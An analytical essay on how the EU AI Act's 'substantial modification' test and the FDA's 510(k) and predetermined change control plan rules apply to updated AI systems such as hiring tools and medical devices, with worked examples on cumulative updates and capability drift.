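The Commission's one-third test applies to companies that retrain a general-purpose model. For high-risk systems, including those built on such models, the AI Act has a separate test that covers the whole product. If someone makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, the law treats the result as a new system, and its provider must carry out a new conformity assessment. Providers of hiring tools must apply this test from 2 December 2027, when their high-risk duties begin.

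### The definition, element by element

Article 3(23), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a substantial modification as a certain kind of change to an AI system after it has reached the market or entered service. A change qualifies only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed. The 2026 amendment left this definition unchanged.

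CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026) suggested four levels at which changes may matter: the model, the system around it (including its tools, data sources and system prompt), safeguards such as output filters, and the organisation of human oversight. An employer that stops requiring a second reviewer might therefore have changed the system. But if recruiters come to trust the tool more, nobody has changed the system, so growing reliance alone can't meet the definition.

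The change must come after the provider first supplies the system in the EU, whether paid or free. It is unclear whether a change meets this condition when a provider tests a new version on live customers. Suppose a vendor sends 5% of its customers' job applications to an updated model to see whether it does better. CERRE notes that this could count either as research on the new version or as use of a modified system. The Act exempts research and testing before market entry, but not testing in real-world conditions. High-risk systems have a separate procedure for such tests, with a written plan and informed consent from the people involved.

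Whether a change was foreseen depends on what the provider wrote in its first assessment. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment body, so the provider of a hiring tool writes its own baseline and later judges whether its update departs from it. CERRE describes the breadth of the first assessment as a strategic choice. A provider that assesses many possible changes at the start does more work then but needs fewer reassessments later.

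Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after sale, or to its performance, are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. According to Recital 128, the provider must also have assessed them at the time. A ranking tool that adjusts its weights every night in response to recruiters' decisions could qualify if its vendor had set limits on the adjustments and tested the tool within them. If the adjustments later went beyond those limits, the exemption would no longer cover the tool.

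The recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which doesn't fit a vendor that installs a new model. That vendor would have to rely on the words "not foreseen or planned" in the general definition, and the Act doesn't say how specific a plan has to be. It would be odd to set a lower standard for replacing the whole model than for adjusting it overnight, so saying "we may change models" is probably not enough. The vendor can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, but it can set limits for any future model, such as a maximum error rate for each group of applicants. US device law allows similar change plans.

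The last element is the effect of the change. Article 3(23) covers changes where compliance "is affected", while Recital 128 includes any change that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system or software architecture. A careful provider would follow the recital, since it can't know whether an update affects compliance until it has checked. CERRE thinks regulators can assume that a change of purpose from one Annex III use to another is substantial. It finds the case less clear when a provider or customer extends a system within a single listed use.

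### Who has to carry out the new assessment

When the original provider makes a substantial modification to a system, it remains the provider and must assess the system again. Under Article 25(1)(b), a deployer, distributor or other third party that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider if the system remains high-risk. An employer that makes such a change to a hiring tool it bought could therefore take over the vendor's duties.

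Under EU product rules, the new provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect, but it must show which aspects those are. The original provider must supply necessary information and reasonable technical access, and the EU's 2026 amendment made failure to do so subject to fines. CERRE finds no direct duty on the new provider to tell the original one about the modification, so a vendor may not learn that a customer has rebuilt its product until the customer asks for documents.

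Providers also have few official standards for assessing their systems. European Parliament Research reports that the first harmonised standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management, came out in October 2026 and that the rest are still in development.

### Can a pure improvement in accuracy be substantial?

The test comes from older EU law on products such as machines and toys. The Blue Guide, the Commission's non-binding guide to product rules, explains when a modified product counts as new. In its 2022 edition, three conditions must all hold:

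1. The modification changes the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the initial risk assessment did not foresee this.
2. The nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased.
3. Someone makes the modified product available, or puts it into service where the relevant law covers that.

The Blue Guide applies the same conditions to software updates. An improvement in accuracy alone could meet the condition about performance but not the one about risk. If a tool that wrongly rejected 10 applicants in 100 now wrongly rejects 5, and nothing else has changed, it is still the same product under the guide.

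Under the AI Act's definition, a change of purpose is enough to make an update a substantial modification. The new purpose doesn't have to be more dangerous than the old one, because the definition does not mention an increase in risk. For a change in performance, the provider has to ask whether compliance "is affected". An improvement does not seem to affect it, because the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and a system that met the requirement before still meets it after improving. Recital 128 also says that the Act follows the established notion of substantial modification in product law. A lawyer could argue that a better result affects compliance as much as a worse one, but that reading seems strained. After an improvement, the provider would still have to correct the accuracy figures in its instructions, but it probably wouldn't need a new assessment.

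Few real updates are this simple, because an update can improve the average result while making results worse for some people. The table shows a hypothetical update to a tool that screens 1,000 applicants.

| Applicants | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 900 who trained in the EU | 810 (90%) | 855 (95%) |
| 100 who trained elsewhere | 90 (90%) | 80 (80%) |
| All 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 935 (93.5%) |

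The updated tool makes 35 fewer errors overall, but twice as many as before about the 100 people who trained outside the EU. CERRE gives uneven accuracy across groups as an example of a change that may affect compliance, and under the Blue Guide an inspector could say that the risk to those people had increased. A vendor that reported only the average would show an improvement without knowing that it might need a new assessment.

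Higher accuracy can also weaken human oversight, which the Act requires for high-risk systems. In the earlier example, the recruiter checked less carefully after an upgrade and missed a larger share of the tool's errors, even though the tool made fewer. If the provider's first assessment relied on the recruiter to catch most errors, that part of the assessment would no longer be true. Final decisions still improved overall, so an authority might reasonably ask the provider to redesign the review step without objecting to the better model.

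The Blue Guide also has a rule for a similar case, the fitting of improved spare parts. If a repairer fits a part that performs better than the original because technology has advanced, the product is not new, provided its performance stays within the range the designer planned. A vendor could argue that a newer language model is just a better part. This argument works for a model that reads dates more reliably, but less well for version 3 of the CV summariser, because the new model can convey who fits the job, which the old one could hardly do.

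### A retailer's hiring system

CERRE applies the definition to the example of a retailer that buys a high-risk system for screening job applications. The vendor has assessed the system for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs against a fixed set of skills. The retailer's HR department later uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a function that judges candidates from video recordings. If the vendor did not anticipate these changes in its first assessment, CERRE thinks they are likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

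The answer is less clear when the retailer changes only one thing. In one variant, it adds no data or functions but uses the system for every job it advertises. This is still within the listed use of recruitment, and CERRE treats the case as open. But intended purpose includes the specific context of use, and the vendor assessed the system only for entry-level shop jobs. There is a good argument that the retailer changes the assessed purpose if it uses the system to rank applicants for finance director.

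In another variant, the HR department periodically retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications, and the model's accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups. If the vendor planned for this and set limits on the shift, retraining within those limits should not require a new assessment. If the vendor made no such plan, the need for one depends on how much the results change. The exemption for systems that keep learning may not apply, because a person starts each round of retraining and the system doesn't adapt by itself. The retailer could also become the provider by pressing a retraining button that the vendor supplied.

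The HR department might instead use the vendor's settings page to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist, leaving the code and training data unchanged. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply. At a cut-off of 70 points, the system shortlists 20 men and 18 women. At 60 points, it shortlists 50 men and 30 women. Nobody has lost a place, but women were 90% as likely as men to be shortlisted before the change and are 60% as likely after it.

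CERRE does not say whether this counts as a substantial modification. The vendor built the settings page, so it could hardly claim not to have foreseen customers using it. It would be sensible for the vendor to test the range of settings it offers and block the rest. If it tested only a cut-off of 70 but allowed anything from 0 to 100, an inspector should probably look first at the vendor's assessment, not at the retailer.

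In the last variant, the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model, and the system's predictions become significantly more or less accurate. CERRE says that whether this counts as a new system depends on whether the first assessment anticipated such an update or the exemption for learning systems covers it. This variant deserves the most suspicion of the four, because a new model can change every ranking at once in ways the vendor did not choose. A vendor that had set limits in advance could test the new model against them and release it within days, but a vendor without such limits would decide what was acceptable only after seeing the results.

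The definition also doesn't require the provider to have made the change itself. If the vendor requests its model by a general alias and the supplier switches that alias to a new version without notice, the vendor's system has still changed. On a literal reading, the vendor could need a new conformity assessment for an update it doesn't know about.

### One update, four hospital systems

CERRE's hospital example concerns four high-risk systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications within 30 days of an operation. System B suggests anaesthetic doses, which are more cautious when A rates the patient as high-risk. System C monitors vital signs on the ward and sets looser alarm limits for patients A rates as low-risk, so that nurses face fewer false alarms. System D helps allocate beds and plan discharges, based partly on C's estimate of whether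 a patient will get worse.

A's vendor then recalibrates its model on a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification.

The update could still cause harm, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the old version of A put a 78-year-old's risk at 12%, the new version puts it at 7%, and the hospital treats anything above 10% as high. C used to sound an alarm for this patient at a pulse of 100, but now does so only at 120. During the night the patient's pulse rises to 112, and no alarm sounds. A's new estimate may well be more accurate, but C's vendor tested the looser limit when the low-risk group was mostly younger patients, for whom a pulse of 112 may be less worrying.

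None of the four systems has undergone a substantial modification, because A's vendor planned its change and nobody changed B, C or D. The test in Article 3(23) compares one system with its own first assessment, but the risk here comes from the connection between several systems. Treating all four as a single system that the hospital put together would not make the test apply, because nobody has assessed that combination, so there is no original version to compare it with.

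CERRE points to two other parts of the Act that may help. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with its suppliers about the information and assistance it needs. This helps if C's vendor built its product on A, but not if the hospital connected the two systems and the vendors have no contract. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, including, where relevant, how they interact with other AI systems. C's vendor might discover the problem through missed alarms. The hospital could find it sooner by running both versions of A on last month's patients and counting how many patients the update moves from high to low risk.

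### Systems with no baseline

Like the hospital's combination, two much larger groups of systems have no assessed baseline. A system that relies on the Article 6(3) exemption has no conformity assessment because it doesn't have to meet the high-risk requirements. A general-purpose system that its provider doesn't treat as high-risk has none either. CERRE concludes that the rules on substantial modification can't apply to such systems in the same way.

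Suppose that two vendors install the same new model. One sells a CV-ranking tool that it has assessed as high-risk, so it must ask whether the new model is a substantial modification. The other sells version 2 of the CV summariser, which it treats as exempt. The substantial modification test doesn't apply to the summariser, because there is no earlier assessment to compare the new model with. If the new model turns the summariser into version 3 and makes it high-risk, the tool will need its first conformity assessment, but nothing prompts the vendor to check. Under the Act, a small change to a tool already under supervision is therefore more likely to be noticed than a large change that should bring a tool under supervision for the first time.

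Article 25(1)(c) covers part of this gap by making a third party that gives a system a high-risk purpose its provider. It doesn't cover a gain in capability when the stated purpose stays the same.

The Commission could ask providers of exempt systems for testable claims like those suggested earlier for version 1 of the CV summariser. Demanding a baseline from every spam filter would be excessive, but exempt systems are a more manageable group. Checking the claims at each update would cost far less than a full conformity assessment.

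### Systems sold before the duties begin

Many high-risk systems will also have no baseline because they were on sale before the rules applied. Article 111(2) exempts these older systems until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, but those intended for private companies have no final deadline.

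In its 2026 amendment, the European Union explained that the date of the first sale determines whether the high-risk duties apply to every later unit of the same type and model. This is generous by the standards of product law, which normally requires each unit to meet the rules in force when it reaches the market, even if the manufacturer has sold the same model for years. A vendor that first sells a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 could still sell it to a new employer in 2032 with no high-risk duties, as long as the design stayed the same. If the design changed significantly, the provider would have to comply in full and carry out a conformity assessment.

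The Act's preamble treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. This is of limited help for systems that predate the Act's duties, because they had no initial assessment in which the provider could have foreseen later changes. In practice, the updated system is compared with its design when the duties began, so providers would be wise to keep a dated copy of the system and its test results. Without these records, an authority would have trouble showing years later that anything important had changed.

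This grace period is reasonable because employers and hospitals have bought systems in good faith, and requiring every vendor to reassess its products at once would overwhelm the people who do the assessments. But it also gives vendors an incentive to release a strong version shortly before the deadline and then avoid improving it. A vendor that rents its model may not be able to do this for long, because the supplier will eventually retire the old version. If the replacement is significantly different, the vendor's grace period could end on a date the supplier chooses.

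### Small updates that add up

A vendor that updates its tool every two weeks makes 26 changes a year, and each may be too small to matter on its own. A process that assesses changes separately can miss their cumulative effects, as with the Boeing 737 MAX.

The share of outcomes that differ between two versions, which *RADE* calls $D$, shows how. If version 0 is the one that the provider assessed, then after $n$ updates

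$$D_{0,n} \le D_{0,1} + D_{1,2} + \dots + D_{n-1,n}$$

Suppose the vendor treats any update that changes less than 5% of shortlisting decisions as routine, then makes six updates that each change 4%. If no decision changes twice, 24% of decisions now differ from those of the assessed version, although every update counted as routine. If later updates reverse earlier ones, the total could be much smaller. The vendor can determine the total only by comparing the latest version with the assessed one.

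The wording of Article 3(23) supports assessing updates either separately or cumulatively. It refers to "a change", which suggests looking at each update on its own. But it also refers to the initial conformity assessment, so a provider that compares each version only with the previous one is arguably using the wrong baseline. The cumulative reading fits the rule's purpose better, because otherwise a provider could avoid reassessment by splitting a large upgrade into smaller ones.

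CERRE proposes that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether a series of smaller updates has together become a substantial modification. It wants routine updates to otherwise remain outside the rules, and warns that a broad interpretation could discourage companies from improving their systems. This concern is serious because a vendor might know how to fix a tool that misreads foreign degrees, but have a reason to wait if the fix would push the total change past a limit and require a new assessment. In the meantime, the tool would keep misreading applicants' foreign degrees.

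A scheduled check would reduce this problem, since no single fix would trigger it. But a system could change well beyond what was originally assessed and not be checked again until the next scheduled date. CERRE doesn't suggest how often to check or how much change is too much, and it acknowledges that the check would add to compliance costs. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the paper's series, though CERRE says the views are the author's own. The paper proposes an extra reassessment even though large software companies would generally prefer fewer.

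Checking an update by running an old set of test applications through the latest version takes little work, and most careful vendors probably do something like it already. Writing up the results for an authority, and reassessing the system if they are bad, would take considerably more. It seems reasonable to ask every provider of a high-risk system to compare versions this way, and to require the write-up and any reassessment only when the results differ greatly.

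### The Commission's guidance

Article 96 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them as planned, but they do not appear to have come out by early December 2026. In its draft classification guidelines of May, the Commission only warns third parties that a substantial modification can make them providers, and leaves the details to the guidelines it is preparing on Article 25.

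CERRE wants the Commission to publish a flowchart and lists of changes that do and do not qualify as substantial modifications, as EU officials have done with lists for software in medical devices. It also recommends drawing on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products that defines the term in almost the same way. Under draft guidance on that law, the question is whether a software update enables new kinds of attack, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. For a hiring tool, the equivalent question would be whether an update creates a new way for a suitable applicant to be rejected, which is more useful to an engineer than asking whether compliance "is affected".

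The Commission is also revising the general product safety framework on which the Blue Guide is based, and CERRE expected a proposal for a European Product Act in 2026. The meaning of "substantial modification" in product law could therefore change again, possibly before providers of hiring tools first have to apply it.

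## Change control for medical-device software

Like the provider of a hiring tool under the EU AI Act, the maker of an AI medical device in the United States assesses its own updates, but it compares them with a version the FDA has already reviewed. Nearly all of these devices reach the market through a premarket notification, called a 510(k). The FDA clears a device if the manufacturer shows that it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale (the "predicate"). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports that 159 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 took this route. The other nine used De Novo, a route for new types of device with no predicate.

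### When a changed device needs a new submission

A federal regulation, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), requires a manufacturer to submit another 510(k) before selling a significantly changed version of a cleared device. A change is significant if it "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change in the device's intended use.

If a manufacturer concludes that a software change could have a significant effect, it needs a new 510(k) even if the new version passes every test. According to the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), which is not binding, tests can only confirm an earlier judgement that no submission is necessary.

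The manufacturer first considers what the change is for. If the aim is to significantly affect safety or effectiveness, a new 510(k) is likely necessary whatever the answers to the remaining questions. Otherwise, the manufacturer works through these:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, a written record is usually enough.
2. Does it only return the software to the specification of the last cleared version? If so, a record is again usually enough.
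3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared version doesn't already control? If so, a new 510(k) is likely necessary.
4. Does preventing serious harm require a new or altered safeguard? If so, a new 510(k) is likely necessary.
5. Could it significantly affect how well the device performs its intended clinical job? If so, a new 510(k) is likely necessary.

In one of the FDA's examples, laboratory software cuts a specimen number short at an invalid character, so "12345%678" becomes "12345" and a result may go to the wrong patient. The maker only has to document the fix, because the cleared specification already covered how to handle invalid characters. A brain-activity monitor that gains a new diagnostic measure needs a new 510(k), because an error in calculating that measure could lead to a misdiagnosis. A surgical robot also needs a new 510(k) if its maker lets the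 instrument move slightly further before a fault stops it, because the change alters a safeguard against serious injury. This is true even though the maker intends the change to reduce needless stops and has found the extra movement safe in its own analysis.

The manufacturer answers all these questions itself, so if it answers wrongly, a change that needs FDA review can still go unnoticed. But the manufacturer has to document each change, including those it doesn't submit, and an FDA investigator can ask for the records. The vendor of an exempt hiring tool in the EU has no comparable duty to record its updates.

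### Improvements count too

The FDA says a significant effect may be positive or negative. It lists an update meant to significantly improve clinical outcomes as an example of a change that likely needs a submission. If an update raised a cancer detector's sensitivity (the share of cancers it finds) from 80% to 95%, the maker would almost certainly need a new 510(k). Under the EU AI Act, an improvement in accuracy alone is probably not a substantial modification.

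The US rule is therefore unusually well suited to catching capability drift. It may apply even when measured performance stays the same. The FDA warns that completely rewriting a core algorithm may require a submission even if the performance claims and risks don't change, because the rewrite may affect performance indirectly. Replacing a diagnostic tool's neural network with a different one seems similar to such a rewrite.

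Reviewing improvements also delays them. Almarie and colleagues report a median of 151 days from submission to clearance for the 510(k) devices of 2024. If hospitals use a tool on 10,000 scans a year that show cancer, and an update would find five more cancers in every 100, then over 151 days the old version misses about 207 cancers that the new one would have found. The review may also expose an update that is worse than its maker believes. Still, the delay gives manufacturers a reason to describe an improvement as routine maintenance. The word "significantly" is vague enough to allow this, since the agency attaches no number to it and admits that companies have sometimes interpreted it differently.

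### Comparing each update with the last cleared version

Manufacturers may make many changes without a submission, but the FDA wants them to compare every new version with the one in their most recently cleared 510(k), not with the previous release. Guidance from 1997 already considered "the sum of the incremental changes", according to an archived FDA page.

Suppose the maker of a cancer detector treats a gain of three percentage points in sensitivity as significant.

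| Version | Sensitivity | Gain over previous version | Gain over cleared version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 85% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 87% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Update 2 | 89% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Update 3 | 91% | 2 points | 6 points |

The second update is already significant compared with the cleared version, but the maker would never submit anything if it compared each version only with the previous one. The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification leaves open whether small updates add up. Under the FDA's guidance they do, because the baseline changes only when the FDA clears a newer version. By then, someone outside the company has looked at the accumulated changes.

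But the comparison covers only what the manufacturer measures. If the detector also became better at judging how fast a tumour is growing, a table of sensitivities wouldn't show it.

### Getting permission in advance

A company that retrains its model every few months could spend much of the year waiting for clearance. It can instead submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) so that the FDA reviews certain future changes along with the device. Once the agency authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission.

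Congress gave predetermined change control plans a statutory basis in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA had proposed the idea in 2019 and accepted the first plans as early as 2020, according to a law firm's alert, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA issued its final guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), was issued in August 2025 and keeps the same three-part structure. The details below come from the 2024 text.

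The plan first describes the modifications. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the company can test, such as higher sensitivity or compatibility with another scanner. The company also has to say how often it expects to update the device, whether the changes will install automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. A plan can allow a device to adapt to one hospital's patients, but the company has to explain in it what would justify the local change.

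The modification protocol describes how the company will make each change, from collecting new data and retraining the model to testing its performance and releasing the update. The company must set its pass marks in advance and keep the test data away from the people developing the model. It compares each new version with both the original device and the latest modified one. If a change fails and the company can't resolve the failure, it records the result and doesn't release the change. The protocol also describes how the company will tell users about an update and watch for problems afterwards.

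In the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change. It also has to consider how the changes affect one another and what happens when it makes all of them. For example, raising the model's sensitivity and using a new scanner might each be safe alone but produce too many false alarms together.

If a company uses a device with a plan as the predicate for a new 510(k), the law also requires it to compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, without the changes made under the plan. A changed version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

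### What a plan cannot cover

By statute, a planned change must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA says the change should generally also stay within the device's indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients it is for, because a new indication would be hard for it to assess in advance. The agency might make an exception for a change such as allowing use with an additional component. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) describes slight adaptations of the intended use as acceptable, which is looser than the final guidance.

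The guidance gives hypothetical examples on both sides of the line:

| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity inside an agreed margin | Predicting that a patient will become unstable |
| Skin-lesion software | Two more smartphones with suitable cameras | Thermal images, or a version for patients |
| Ventilator software | Better settings for a subgroup of patients | The same improvement, tested against a different reference standard |
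| Feeding-tube software | Higher sensitivity and more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung |

If a company departs from its plan, its device generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can go to court to seize it or stop its sale. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission too.

The patient monitor is the guidance's clearest case of capability drift. Its maker retrains the model to improve sensitivity, but the measured sensitivity and false-alarm rate don't change. The maker notices that the new model can predict instability before it begins, which the old one couldn't do, and wants to advertise this ability. The FDA says this requires a new submission because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

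In this example the maker both notices the new ability and wants to claim it. The guidance doesn't cover a maker who does neither. The retrained monitor would pass every test in its plan, and its labelling would still seem accurate. But if its alarms began sounding twenty minutes earlier, nurses might respond to patients who look well, or learn to ignore the alarms. The general rule would still apply, because the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but the plan's tests would give the maker no reason to apply it.

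### A worked example: fractures on wrist X-rays

Suppose a company sells software that marks fractures on wrist X-rays. The FDA cleared it with a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it marks 86 of every 100 X-rays that show a fracture and 10 of every 100 that don't. The company's plan allows it to retrain the model on new images from the same types of machine and raise sensitivity to between 88% and 94%, if specificity stays at or above 88%. The company tests each version on 2,000 X-rays, 400 of which show a fracture.

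The first update marks 368 of the 400 fractures, so its sensitivity is 92%. Since part of the gain could be luck, the plan also requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to exceed the original 86%:

$$0.92 - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{400}} \approx 0.893$$

The update wrongly marks 176 of the 1,600 other X-rays, which gives a specificity of 89%. The update passes, so the company can release it without asking the FDA. The company still has to record the change, update the labelling and tell users. It should also be careful about reusing the same 2,000 X-rays. If it tried ten models on them and kept the best, some of the apparent improvement would come from chance, and the FDA asks companies how they will prevent this.

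The next update marks fractures just as well as before and also marks possible bone tumours, with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Both figures are better than those for fractures, but the company needs a new submission because tumours are a new finding outside the plan. The new function in the FDA's feeding-tube example also falls outside the plan, even though it is as accurate as the old one.

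Software that detects tumours as accurately as fractures is not necessarily as safe to use for both. If 100 of every 100,000 wrist X-rays show a tumour, the software finds 95 of them and wrongly marks 4,995 other X-rays, so only about one mark in 54 is correct. A radiologist who is used to trusting the fracture marks might send dozens of people without tumours for further scans to find one tumour. That may be worthwhile, but the evidence on fractures can't show whether it is.

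A third update might raise fracture sensitivity to 98%, above the planned range. The FDA's examples don't cover this case. The plan in one example, for an ultrasound device, requires sensitivity and specificity to improve significantly but sets no upper limit. Such a plan protects patients from a worse tool but treats a large improvement the same as a modest one. An upper limit would make the company check whether radiologists had stopped looking for the fractures the software still misses. It would also delay a very good update, so I would have the company do that check itself first and submit the update only if it found a problem.

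### How many devices have a plan

The FDA had authorised about 1,250 AI-enabled devices by 2025, according to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*. Most of them probably have no change plan, since Almarie and colleagues found change plans in the public summaries of only 28 (16.7%) of the 168 devices authorised in 2024.

| Group | Devices authorised in 2024 | With a plan | Share |
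|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 125 | 15 | 12% |
| All other specialties | 43 | 13 | 30% |
| US manufacturers | 71 | 17 | 24% |
| Other manufacturers | 97 | 11 | 11% |

Radiology accounts for more than half of the change control plans only because it has so many devices. Companies in other specialties were two and a half times as likely as radiology companies to have a plan, although the numbers are small.

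Almarie and colleagues attribute the modest uptake partly to companies' uncertainty about what the FDA expects. Timing also matters, because the final guidance came out on 4 December 2024 and nearly all of these companies submitted their devices with only a draft to follow. The share could be considerably higher now.

The public summaries also make it hard for outsiders to track how a device changes. Only 49 of the 168 reported both sensitivity and specificity, and without those figures a hospital can't tell how far an update has moved from the version the FDA reviewed. Almarie and colleagues also cite a review in which nearly a fifth of AI devices on the US market were advertised for capabilities outside their cleared indications. A change plan would not have authorised those claims, so some companies may be expanding their devices' uses without going through either route.

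At least one published paper describes a plan in use. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* covers an update to Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease without surgery. The updated version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, with no patient appearing in both the training and test data. The company also had to confirm that the new version was not meaningfully worse for particular groups of patients. These checks are sensible for an update to one diagnosis, and the example shows that a plan can work for a device with such a narrow purpose.

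### Significant changes in the EU

EU device law also has a rule for changes, but its best-known guidance on software, MDCG 2020-3, covers only devices certified under the EU's older directives. A group of national device authorities published the guidance in 2020 and revised it in 2023. Manufacturers may keep selling these devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type, provided they make no significant change to the design or intended purpose.

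Under the software chart in the 2020 version, significant changes include a changed algorithm, a new diagnostic feature, a major change of operating system, a new way of presenting data, and the replacement of a user's input with an automatic control loop. Bug fixes that pose no safety risk, security updates and cosmetic changes are not significant. The FDA would treat many of these cases the same way, but the consequences differ. A US manufacturer submits the changed device under the rules it already knows. An EU manufacturer that significantly changes an older device loses the transition period and must certify the whole product under the stricter current regulation, so it has a strong reason to keep an old algorithm even if it has a better one ready.

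For devices already certified under the current regulation, the manufacturer must report substantial changes in its quality system or range of devices to its notified body. For the highest-risk devices, the manufacturer needs that body's approval for any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use.

The European Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise device law would add predetermined change control plans to this system. A manufacturer would agree on a plan with its notified body and could then make the listed changes without separate approval. Until the proposal becomes law, a manufacturer that plans changes in advance under Article 43(4) of the AI Act may still need its notified body's approval for the same changes under device law.

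### Can a plan cover a language model?

These rules have hardly been applied to language models yet. No medical device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way when MedTech Dive reported on the subject in autumn 2026. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) takes the absence of authorised generative devices as a sign that the FDA may lack the tools to evaluate them. The absence could equally reflect companies' efforts to keep their products outside device law, where many medical chatbots and summarisers remain.

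Some researchers expect change plans to work for medical AI that keeps learning after release. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) calls the plans "the regulatory hinge" for such systems. Regulators built the approval process for products that stay the same, but a change plan lets them approve a method of changing the product.

This could work for a language model with one measurable job. Suppose the record summariser from the earlier example were an authorised device, and its vendor planned to replace the model once a year. The vendor could promise to release a new model only if its summaries of 500 test records included at least 98% of the abnormal results and named no disease absent from the record. The vendor wouldn't need to predict how the next model would differ. It is uncertain whether the FDA would accept this, because it asks for specific changes and a reason for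 each change to a model's architecture, and the vendor could say little about what its supplier would change.

The main objection is that nobody can list a general model's new abilities in advance, so nobody can write tests for them. For example, a new model in the summariser could include every abnormal result and name no disease, but still arrange four findings so that most doctors would think of myeloma. It would pass both tests. The general rule on significant changes would still apply to this new ability, but the vendor would have to discover the ability first. A test like the one suggested for the CV summariser, with doctors instead of recruiters, could reveal it, but the vendor would have to think of that test before it had any reason to suspect a change.

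The FDA began to address these questions in August 2026 with a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper changes no policy, and comments closed on 19 October. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering several levels of control over changes, from a note in the manufacturer's records to prior FDA authorisation, with change plans as one option. A summary by the consultancy Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, quotes the idea of retesting a modified device "against the same capabilities", which would show whether the device had become worse at its old tasks but not whether it could now do something new.

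Lenz (2026) describes a more basic difficulty in *Regulating a Moving Target*: manufacturers derive pass marks from a statement of what the device should do, but the FDA hasn't explained how to write that statement for software with open-ended outputs. Lenz also points out that design changes trigger new testing after release, but a generative device's performance may drift without any distinct change. By contrast, the monitor whose alarms sound earlier was retrained on a specific date, and someone could have checked it then.

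The change may also come from a supplier. The FDA holds the manufacturer responsible for the finished device, as Covington notes, and has asked how manufacturers could use contracts and technical controls to detect updates to a model they rent. In 2017, it had already told manufacturers to know which versions of off-the-shelf software their devices contained. A company that requests a model by a general alias can't know which version it is using. The model behind DeepSeek's alias, mentioned earlier, changed about once every two months, while the median 510(k) takes five months. A vendor that submitted each release for clearance would still be waiting for a decision on one when the next two arrived. It would have to stay on a fixed version and rely on the supplier to keep that version available for long enough.

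The FDA has also suggested that developers of general models could voluntarily give it confidential information about their models, which device makers could then cite in their own submissions. Device makers would then not each need to get the same facts from the developer. This wouldn't replace testing the finished device, because the developer doesn't know what instructions or medical records the device maker will add.

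Manufacturers may increasingly use one language model to judge whether another has improved. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on change plans calls for justified reference standards and protected test data, but sets no validation thresholds for these AI judges. A company could retrain a summariser until the judge preferred its output, even if the new summaries misled doctors. The paper proposes that the company document an independent clinical evaluation of any update a judge selects. This would slow down updates, but doctors would see the summaries, and they are more likely than the judge to notice that the summaries have started to imply diagnoses.

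## How regulators move the line or reclassify a product

The rules on updates compare a product with an earlier version of itself. Regulators can also act when a product hasn't been updated, either by changing the rule for every vendor of such a tool or by reclassifying one vendor's product. For example, the European Commission could add "summarising job applications" to the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, or a national authority could find that version 3 of the CV summariser is already high-risk.

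A missed rise in risk or an outdated threshold usually calls for a new rule, and an unnoticed crossing for a decision about one product. The AI Act provides for both:

| Power | Who it affects | Who starts it | Evidence required | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a use to Annex III (Article 7) | Everyone | Commission | The use is in a listed area and at least as risky as the listed uses | No deadline for drafting, then three to six months for objections |
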